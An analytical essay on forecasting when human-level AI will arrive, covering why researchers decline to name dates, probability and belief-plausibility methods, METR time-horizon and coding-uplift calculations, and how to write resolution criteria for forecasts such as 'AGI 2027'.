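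A third reason, which Russell's experience supports, is that people will repeat a number without its uncertainty. Ord says most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, four years away, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Almost anyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five.

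In July 2026, Toby Ord recorded a long interview about mistakes people make with timelines, one of which is to take the central estimate and ignore the error bars. The introduction to the interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists among his beliefs that "Transformative AI is likely a decade away," without giving any error bars.

Declining to give a year does little to prevent this. Russell gave no year in Davos, and a newspaper still ran his remarks with a picture of robots. The full title of a late-2025 podcast interview with him, *The man who wrote the book on AI*, includes the claim that 2030 might be the point of no return. If an interviewer or editor will supply a year anyway, the researcher may do better to give a range first.

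Reputation explains more refusals than researchers usually admit. Of the 21 people who wouldn't give Ford a public date, 16 gave him a private one, so most of them had a guess but didn't want their names on it. Their reluctance is understandable, but it isn't evidence about AI, and it prevents anyone from checking later who was right. Social pressure can also push researchers toward early dates. Brooks thinks his colleagues are too optimistic because of a worry he has an acronym for, which *The Ghost in the Goalpost* spells out as "Fear Of Being A Wimpy Techno-Pessimist And Looking Stupid Later." Employers add to the pressure, since a company's date can affect its funding and its standing with governments.

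Finally, some people say that the date makes no difference to what anyone should do now. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when the physicist Leo Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years, but his warning was still useful. Yudkowsky had argued years earlier, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that people shouldn't wait for a clear signal before acting.

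Someone who wants to act immediately may not need to know the exact year, but they do need a rough range. In a 2009 conversation, Yudkowsky thought that superintelligence would follow within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought "a few thousand years" more reasonable. According to MIRI's essay, those two answers call for completely different policies. Szilard's letter would also have made little sense if he had thought that a bomb was a thousand years away.

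Probabilities also matter for individual decisions. Ord used to think there wasn't time to write another book, since a book needs about five years from first plan to real influence. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book would probably still arrive in time. If he had put the chance at 90%, he would presumably have dropped the book.

### Whether a number needs something behind it

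In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a probability should not be trusted without support, and that a forecaster can support one in only three ways. The first is a reference class, a set of similar past events, such as the accident records that a car insurer uses. The second is a theory reliable enough to calculate from. For example, scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency changes with size. The third, for a forecaster who has neither, is a record of good judgment on other questions.

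Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of human extinction from AI lack support, because nothing comparable has happened before and there is no theory to calculate from. Forecasters' answers also differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the published graph.

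A track record doesn't help either, because ordinary scoring can hardly detect errors about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never says less than 1%. Showing reliably that the other is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion with another, the Brier score.

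The point about theory applies almost completely to dates. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize estimates of the computing power AGI would need, which usually assume that it must match the brain's and then guess how much the brain computes. A reference class does exist, since people have tried to date other inventions, but it gives very little guidance. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away (a thousand, in the version that Yudkowsky and Soares tell), and they flew in 1903. People have been saying that fusion power is twenty years away for about half a century.

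The argument about track records is much weaker for dates, because the probabilities aren't tiny. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 30% of the time, and one forecaster always gives them a 30% chance while another always gives them 60%. If they are judged by the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, about 25 independent questions are enough for the better forecaster to come out ahead 95% of the time. Forecasts about AI aren't independent, since one surge of progress can decide many questions at once, so the real number would be higher, but still far below a trillion.

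Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting AI milestones is "more achievable and meaningful" than forecasting extinction, and that success at it is evidence of future success. But they worry that the milestones people can judge clearly may not matter much. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast of 96% for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Someone who forecasts milestones like that well might not be as good at forecasting when AI will be able to do every job.

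They also object only to using forecasts in public policy, where officials have to justify costly restrictions to people who disagree. They don't mind if companies or individuals use forecasts. A student choosing a career can therefore accept their whole argument and still want a forecast date.

Molly Hickman, who had a professional interest in the matter because she worked at Metaculus, replied within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She defends giving probabilities even for rare and distant events, and thinks they can be useful for policy. One reason she gives is accountability, because stated probabilities, unlike silence or vague warnings, let people track who has been consistently accurate about AI progress.

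In the comments preserved on AI Snake Oil, a reader named Aryeh Englander made a point that seems more damaging. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast these things. The same question applies to anyone who refuses to name a date and then acts as if it were distant. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as usual because the experts also consider it credible that it won't.

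### What silence costs, and what a distribution claims

People who decline to forecast still make decisions that depend on what they expect. Suppose a researcher can spend six years either on quick projects or on one long project that is worth three times as much as the quick ones combined, but worthless if human-level AI arrives before it is finished. The long project is the better choice only if the chance of arrival within six years is below two-thirds. A researcher who chooses it has in effect accepted that limit, but not a date, because any estimate from zero to 66% would justify the same choice. People who decline to forecast are right that they can often act without settling on a number, but they still need some view of how likely arrival is.

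Researchers who decline to name a date also affect what other people hear about AI timelines. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that the head of Google DeepMind has narrowed his forecast to two or three years. Researchers who think nobody can know the date produce few headlines to compete with that one. MIRI suspected in 2013 that people who expected AI soon were more likely to say so in public, which would make published predictions lean early even if no one exaggerated.

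A wide probability distribution seems to be a good alternative to naming a date, because it can express ignorance and still be useful to planners. MIRI's 2013 essay proposed that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. This implies at least a 30% chance of AI before 2113, which is incompatible with great confidence in Aaronson's few thousand years. Ord's range of 3 to 100 years is similarly wide, but a government could still use it to justify preparing for early arrival while also starting projects that take a decade.

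One objection to giving even a very wide probability distribution is that it may imply knowledge the forecaster doesn't have. Someone with no idea when human-level AI will arrive might give a 50% chance that it arrives by 2030, and the same chance that it arrives by 2050. Together, those answers imply that it has no chance of arriving between the two years. To avoid this, the forecaster has to decide how much probability to assign to each period, but has no basis for deciding.

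Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability of AI catastrophe hides how much we don't know. Suppose we can see only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. One third is then a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star. But we know only that at least one of the six sides has a star and that at most four do. Lohn calls the guaranteed share (1/6) Belief and the largest possible share (4/6) Plausibility, and the gap between them is due to ignorance. He thinks full probability distributions are only a small improvement, since they impose a structure that is "rarely justified."

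The method carries over to dates fairly easily. An expert divides a total of 1 into evidence for an outcome, evidence against it and ignorance, and the probability is the evidence for divided by all the evidence. Take two experts who both give even odds of human-level AI by 2035:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
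| First expert | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Second expert | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first expert has studied the question and found the evidence balanced, while the second knows almost nothing and has good reason to refuse to answer. With no evidence, the formula would divide zero by zero and give no probability.

Lohn concedes that his numbers are also attempts "to quantify the unknowable," that experts have had less practice with them, and that different rules for combining them can give strange and conflicting results. An official who learns that human-level AI by 2035 has a Belief of 0.01 and a Plausibility of 0.99 must still decide how much to spend on preparing for it. For that decision, a rough range with an explanation of how little evidence supports it seems better than a precise curve or no forecast at all.

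### Telling an informative refusal from an evasive one

MIRI's more recent answer gives no year but is still informative. Its researchers would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. They also say what they don't know, including whether current designs can get there at all. Yudkowsky guesses that getting there will take between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The answer is weaker on what evidence would change it, because MIRI expects it to stay unclear how far away superintelligence is, even as AI improves.

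Ord is more helpful there because he gives a timeframe that readers can check. If scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, he would see that as a sign that further conceptual breakthroughs may be necessary.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they won't give a date, but they don't set bounds on it either. Their main evidence that nobody can forecast AI is that Metaculus kept moving its date earlier, from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033, as progress surprised people. Repeated surprises in one direction are a reason to expect AI sooner, as well as to be uncertain. Their answer is best read as a forecast, without a number, that AI will possibly arrive very soon.

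Amodei's reply in Davos was only partly testable. He named a mechanism, AI that helps to build its successors, so evidence that this isn't happening would count against his forecast. But "not that far off" could mean one year late or five. In early 2025 he had said that such systems would almost certainly arrive by 2030, and the useful follow-up would have been to ask whether he still thought so.

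"Nobody can predict the future" is the least informative answer, because it is equally true of next month's weather, which people still forecast. A listener can define human-level AI, then ask whether the speaker would be surprised if it arrived within three years, and whether they would be surprised if it still hadn't arrived in thirty. Someone with no idea should answer no to both. Anyone who answers yes to either has a forecast and can explain the reasons for it. A researcher who won't answer either question may be worried about something other than accuracy, and might answer anonymously, as sixteen of Ford's interviewees did.

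## Telling the remaining distance apart from the arrival date

Stuart Russell's estimate that AGI is several major breakthroughs away gives only a distance. To turn it into a date, a forecaster also needs a speed:

time until arrival = remaining distance ÷ speed

Suppose human-level AI needs as much further progress as the field used to make in ten years. It is ten years away at the old speed, and five at twice that speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. At those speeds, the same distance would take 3.3 to 7.7 years. If the distance could also be as little as 5 or as much as 20 years of progress at the old speed, the wait could be as short as 1.7 years or as long as 15.

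Dividing the remaining distance by a best guess for the speed also tends to give too early a date. If the distance is six units and the speed is equally likely to be one or three units a year, the average speed is two, which gives a wait of three years. But the actual wait would be either six years or two, which average to four.

The formula also assumes a constant speed. If AI speeds up AI research, a forecaster has to add up the progress made in each period until it equals the remaining distance. If that distance would take ten years at the old speed, and research starts at twice that speed and doubles its speed every year, the work takes about 2.2 years, compared with five at a constant doubled speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

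### A funded project, a benchmark trend and a missing idea

Sometimes people know the distance and are unsure only of the speed. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners knew that they had about three billion letters of DNA to read, but not how quickly the machines would improve. They allowed 15 years, and after 13 they announced that they had finished. Their definition of "finished" left out about 8% of the genome, which their methods could not read, and other scientists did not complete the genome until 2022. Forecasts of this kind usually go wrong because of delays, and if the funding ends, the work stops and there is no longer an arrival date.

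The nearest equivalent in AI may be whole brain emulation, copying a brain in enough detail to run it as software. MIRI suggested in 2013 that the arrival of emulation might be easier to predict than that of other kinds of AI, because much of the work is scaling up existing microscopy and simulation. But nobody had yet emulated even a roundworm, so it was unclear how much detail a copy would need.

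A benchmark trend makes the speed of AI progress easier to know than the remaining distance to human-level AI. A score shows how far an AI is from the top of that test, which may be nowhere near human level. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace of" machines far more intelligent than themselves. Someone who had combined Good's claim with Ray Kurzweil's extrapolation of chess progress would have been right about chess but wrong to expect ultraintelligent machines around 1997. MIRI concluded that a useful trend must be predictable and include a level that reliably implies human-level AI, and it knew of no trend with both properties. The essay *METR Time Horizons* similarly suggests that AI might max out current measures without becoming AGI. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often reach their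 ceiling within two years of release.

If progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, we don't know how far away human-level AI is or how fast we are approaching it. David Hilbert had the same problem when he predicted the order in which some theorems would be proved and got it backwards. Someone who has worked on a proof for ten years may be an afternoon away from finishing it, or may be using a method that can never work.

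Much of the disagreement about AI is over which of these situations the field is in. If scaling up current methods is enough to reach human-level AI, the remaining work resembles a funded project with a poorly defined end point. If Yann LeCun is right that language models can't get there, their rising scores may be a poor measure of how much work remains.

### Whether the builders know how close they are

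Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) opens with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students answered a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm gets people to leave mainly because everyone then knows that leaving won't look foolish, and that no equivalent signal will precede AGI.

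One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that even the builders may misjudge the distance. Besides Wilbur Wright's fifty-year forecast for flight, he cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction and three years later supervised the first one. Yudkowsky also describes asking a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panelist named a score of 80 or 90% on the Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, the best score on that test rose unexpectedly by a large amount, though it stayed below 80%.

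Yudkowsky claims, in a passage quoted in a MetaFilter discussion of the essay, that important technologies very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up," even to some of the scientists closest to the work. A reader there objected that AI has had the opposite problem, because it has seemed ten years away for longer than the reader has been alive. The objection is serious because the essay's examples were selected. Wright and Fermi are included because they succeeded soon after doubting themselves, while inventors who correctly thought they were far from success don't make good anecdotes. The examples prove that builders can be close without knowing it, but to show that this happens "very often," Yudkowsky would need a sample that also included the failures.

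Fermi is also a weaker example than he looks. He called the possibility remote and explained that he meant ten percent, and his colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if they might die of it. Someone who is 90% confident that something is impossible gives it a 10% chance, and such things should happen one time in ten.

As Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium in late 1942, they counted neutrons and worked out in advance roughly how many layers a chain reaction would need. Within three years, the question had changed from whether a reaction was possible to how much more they had to build. So people building a technology may be badly wrong early on and quite well informed near the end, and it would help to know which stage AI is at.

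METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) may be the nearest thing to an alarm so far, and it moved many people's forecasts earlier. But it didn't give everyone a clear warning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organizations remained very unsure how to interpret that evidence.

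### Saying "20 years" every 20 years

People have often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were speaking in. A forecaster can keep giving the same number of years without being irrational.

Suppose that AI needs one missing idea, and that each year has the same chance *h* of producing it. For even odds within 20 years, the chance of 20 years passing without it must be one half:

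(1 − *h*)²⁰ = 0.5, so *h* ≈ 3.4% a year

If the idea hasn't arrived after 20 years, the hazard rate is still 3.4%, and the right forecast is again even odds within 20 years. Someone who made this forecast in 1960, 1980 and 2000 would have seen all three periods pass without the event. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1/8, the same as getting three heads in a row.

Forecasters who are unsure of the hazard rate, the chance that human-level AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, should lower their estimate of it as years pass without success. For example, a forecaster in 1960 might have assumed a constant hazard rate and thought it equally likely that AI had an even chance of arriving within 20 years or within 100 years. The probability of 60 years without success is 12.5% under the faster hypothesis and 66% under the slower one. By 2020, the forecaster should therefore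 have lowered the probability of the faster hypothesis from 50% to 16%, and the chance of success in the next 20 years from 31% to 19%. Only new evidence that AI was getting closer could justify repeating the original forecast.

A constant hazard rate suits a search in which nobody can see partial progress and the effort stays about the same, but far more people and money go into AI research now than in 1980. If twice as many people look for an idea, each with the same chance of finding it as before, the hazard rate roughly doubles, and a 50% chance of success within 20 years becomes about 75%. So anyone who said "20 years" in 1980 and says it again now must think the problem is harder than they used to.

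The model also fails if AI needs several ideas in succession. Suppose it needs two, and each has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years of the one before. The chance of getting both within 20 years is only 15%, but once somebody finds the first, the chance of getting the second in the next 20 years is 50%. The forecast should therefore change each time somebody finds one of the ideas, and a person who never changes it is ignoring evidence. The model doesn't excuse an unchanged forecast on a construction project either. A contractor who has laid half the track and still says "20 years" has either slowed down or discovered that the line is longer than expected.

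### Asking how far AI has come

The economist Robin Hanson tried to estimate the remaining distance by asking about past progress. In an informal survey he reported in 2012, he asked AI researchers how much of the way to human-level ability their own subfield had come in the previous 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10%, and most saw no acceleration. At 10% every 20 years, the remaining 90% would take 180 years. At 5%, the remaining 95% would take 380 years.

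The question is sensible in that it asks researchers about work they know rather than asking them to guess a year. But they still have to judge where human level is, which is the hard part. The sample was small, and extrapolating from it assumes that each subfield will keep advancing at its own pace. Language models instead advanced translation, question answering and programming with much the same methods. MIRI objects to estimates like these on the grounds that nobody knows how to divide up human abilities or how much each one matters, and that progress in software is irregular.

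In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to settle the division in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57.

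The remaining points may not come as quickly as the last thirty. The score rose by 30 points in 29 months, or about one a month. At that rate, the other 43 would take some three and a half years and bring the score to 100 in early 2029. But GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and none for storing long-term memories. If durable memory needs a new idea, those ten points could take longer than the other 33 together. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the abilities equally, and they warn that a system could score 90 and still be badly impaired because it remembered nothing. A score of 100 would also fall well short of HLMI, because it means matching a well-educated adult, who can't do every job, and because the test ignores physical work and cost.

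### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure today is the length of task that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI on the same tasks, fits a curve of the AI's success rate against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

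The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person does. Its chance of success also varies between tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

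The first three rows below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data in October 2026. The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November update.

| Model | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval | Time horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
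| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | | |

The intervals widened as the models improved because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR noted in March 2026 that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

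The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. Faisal gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, and at that rate an error of this size would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

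However, the pace of progress can change. The original paper projected that AI would reach month-long tasks, or 167 working hours, in 2030, based on a doubling every six or seven months. If AI reaches 40-hour tasks in November 2026 and the length then doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027. Some of the change in the estimated pace came from METR's choice of tasks. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

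Equal multiples of task length are not equal increases in difficulty for AI, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of a rapid rise on the chart may come from AIs crossing a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

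The hardest problem is that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to human-level AI. In a January 2026 METR note on the measure's limits, one of the original paper's main authors says there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the doublings would have to get shorter, and the date would depend on how quickly they shorten. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in 3 years. If each takes 5% less, it takes 6 years, and if each takes 2% less, 15 years. There is little evidence for choosing between such rates. According to the note, changing one setting of this kind can move the arrival of the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2050.

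Forecasters can also lower the level of ability they think is required because a new model impresses them. In early 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. He estimated that time horizons double every four months, so this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

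METR's tasks also leave out much of what people do at work. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can mark most of them. The horizon can be far shorter for other kinds of work. The January note puts it at 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and at about two minutes for an earlier Claude model guiding real-world coffee-making. METR added some tasks that require judgment for the November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

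Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would be a year and a half behind the estimates. A bigger problem is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, so the gap was widening. Four months is a short time to infer a trend from, but if this one continues, METR's doubling time is the wrong one to use for real work.

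### The coding uplift calculation

Nobody could say what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, so the AI Futures Project looked for a measure with a clearer endpoint. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) chose coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so they subtract one to get AI's contribution and assume this contribution doubles at regular intervals.

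Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a finish at 20x. The contribution must then grow from 1 to 19:

- doublings needed: log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.25
- time needed: 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Finish | Doublings | Months | Date |
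|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

Moving the finish from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. The method is attractive because people can disagree a good deal about the finish and still get similar dates. The starting point matters far more, because when AI contributes almost nothing, tiny differences in its contribution count as whole doublings. A starting uplift of 1.2x instead of 1.04x would hardly be noticeable in an office, but it brings the date forward by almost a year.

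The starting point is also hard to measure. Kokotajlo arrived at 2x by weighing conflicting evidence. A METR study had found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labor, and AI presumably speeds up coding more than the other parts of that labor.

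To measure how much time AI saves engineers, Epoch AI studied code from 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and used language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken them without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something else.

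The 5-month doubling time also started from survey data. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x with one model and 4x with another about seven months later. The uplift above 1x therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The later model was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, so the AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months, partly because he deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland, who had a sense that growth was slower.

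The two surveys aren't directly comparable, since the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. The group argues that employees' exaggeration won't distort the trend unless it grows over time. This holds if they always overstate AI's contribution by the same proportion. But if they always overstate their total speed by 20%, for example, the true figures are 1.04x and 3.3x, and AI's contribution would have doubled about every five weeks. That rate is hard to believe, and the example shows that two survey answers can't support a firm conclusion about the trend.

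The finish of 20x is a judgment rather than a measurement. The group's full model implied 32x, which they lowered because the model doesn't allow for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people would. The arithmetic is exact, but all three of its inputs are judgments, and the other two started from surveys and a study that disagree.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post asked why speeding up programmers should make them dispensable. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people still had to do the other 5%, engineers would be 20 times faster, but a company that fired them would produce nothing. A reply argued that AI's share of the work is growing continuously, so the speedup is a fair proxy for how much is left. That seems reasonable if the last few percent resemble the rest. But if they consist of deciding what to build, or noticing that something is subtly wrong, the speedup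 could pass 20x while the company still needed its engineers.

Less than three months after this calculation, METR's report cast doubt on the speeds in the group's full model. Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even in the most aggressive version of the August model, the chance of this happening by November was below 4%. Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is also a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research depends on computing power as well as labor. The group looked for the flaw in its model but reached no firm conclusion.

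In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) kept distance and speed apart. He concluded that AI has less far to go than he had thought before it fully automates AI research, and that it is getting there faster. He was less sure that progress would keep accelerating after that. More research labor has roughly doubled the speed of progress so far without a shortage of computing power holding it back, but he thinks a shortage could still come later.

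## Defining the event so that a forecast can be settled

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo put the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028, and in November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. To judge these forecasts, someone will have to decide whether an Automated Coder exists. By definition, it exists if a leading lab would rather give up its human software engineers than its coding AI, but no lab is ever likely to face that choice. Enthusiasts and critics could therefore disagree about whether the milestone had been reached, and neither side could prove the other wrong.

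To avoid this, forecasters write down in advance the conditions that will decide the matter, which they call resolution criteria. A complete set covers seven things:

- the event: Sarma and colleagues separate AI that can do the work, organizations that use it, and a society that changes as a result, and years may pass between these
- the threshold: how well the AI must perform, on what share of tasks and at what cost
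- the evidence: which tests or documents count, and whether a company's own results are enough
- the judge: who decides, and who takes over if that person is no longer available
- the deadline: the last day for the event, and the last day for evidence of it
- conditions on the world: developments that would void the forecast, such as a legal ban
- a rule for unclear cases

Even careful forecasters leave gaps in how they define an event. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a summer of news about theorems proved by AI, the forecaster assumed the prediction had been wrong, but then checked and found the case more ambiguous than expected. Proving a theorem is different from getting a paper accepted, and journals take months to decide.

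The person judging a question can also disappear. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, so the traders had to discuss whether to borrow another market's rules. *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a standing group willing to do the work of resolving hard questions.

### "AGI 2027"

The list of nine forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) ends with the words "AGI 2027." Nathan Benaich's team has published forecasts every year since 2018 and graded them a year later. State of AI Report (2026) requires each forecast to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and adds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." "AGI 2027" has only a deadline, and even that is unclear because the team will grade the forecast in the autumn of 2027, before the year ends.

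Lee sorted the nine forecasts by how hard it will be to grade them from public information. Four are easy to grade, including one that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable when an AI agent buys something. Grading two others depends on whether companies disclose security incidents. Another two involve comparisons that people could measure in different ways, such as whether an AI team "beats" human-led research. Lee found only "AGI 2027" impossible to grade.

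Lee also offers two defenses of it. It may have been a flourish for the publication's tenth anniversary rather than a serious measurement. Leaving out a definition of AGI could also be more honest, since the choice of definition largely decides the answer. The second defense has some merit, but Benaich could have given two definitions with a probability for each.

A checkable version might look like this:

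| | "AGI 2027" as published | A version someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AGI | A company sells a single AI system that does office work better than very good professionals |
| Threshold | None | It beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 270 of 300 tasks, drawn at random from 30 occupations, at no more than five times the cost |
| Evidence | None | People from each occupation compare the AI's work with the professional's, without knowing which is which |
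| Judge | Benaich's team | Three people named now: one chosen by Benaich, one by a skeptic, and one by those two |
| Deadline | 2027 | On sale by December 31, 2027, with test results by March 31, 2028 |
| Conditions | None | Void if a government bans the sale of such systems first |
| Unclear cases | Half credit for a "partial" | No half credit; if nobody completes the test, the forecast counts as wrong |

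An AI that was actually better on only 88% of such tasks would still pass about one time in six by luck.

Benaich might reject this version, and the choice of threshold matters a great deal. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) applies a definition under which GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, already counts as AGI. Under that definition, Benaich made the prediction a month after AGI had arrived. Under LEAP's stricter definition, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

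The team's earlier grades show how much a score can depend on the rule for unclear cases. The team calls a forecast "partial" if the direction was right but a specific condition failed. Of the ten forecasts from 2025, it graded two as hits, five as partials and three as misses. The score is 20% if partials get no credit, 45% if they get half credit, and 70% if they get full credit. For all 69 forecasts graded since 2018 (33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses), the three scores are 48%, 57% and 67%.

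Some of the hits look generously graded. In 2021 the team predicted that small hybrid models would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth as many parameters. The model it cited as evidence scored 89.53%, against 90.88% for the best model, and had about a fifth as many parameters, so it met neither condition. The team also predicted that AI agents would surpass human performance in rich game environments, and counted this as a hit because two systems had made "progress in this direction." Regrading both as partial hits would lower the strict hit rate from 48% to 45%. Outsiders can check the grades only because the team publishes a reason for each one and leaves the forecasts' original wording unchanged, which few other forecasters do.

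The team's forecasts were easier to settle when they included numbers. For example, it predicted that AI agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales and that spending on agent advertising would reach $5 billion. Neither figure was established, so the forecast was a clear miss. Lee considers this the most useful result of the year because it shows that agents had started shopping but weren't yet buying much.

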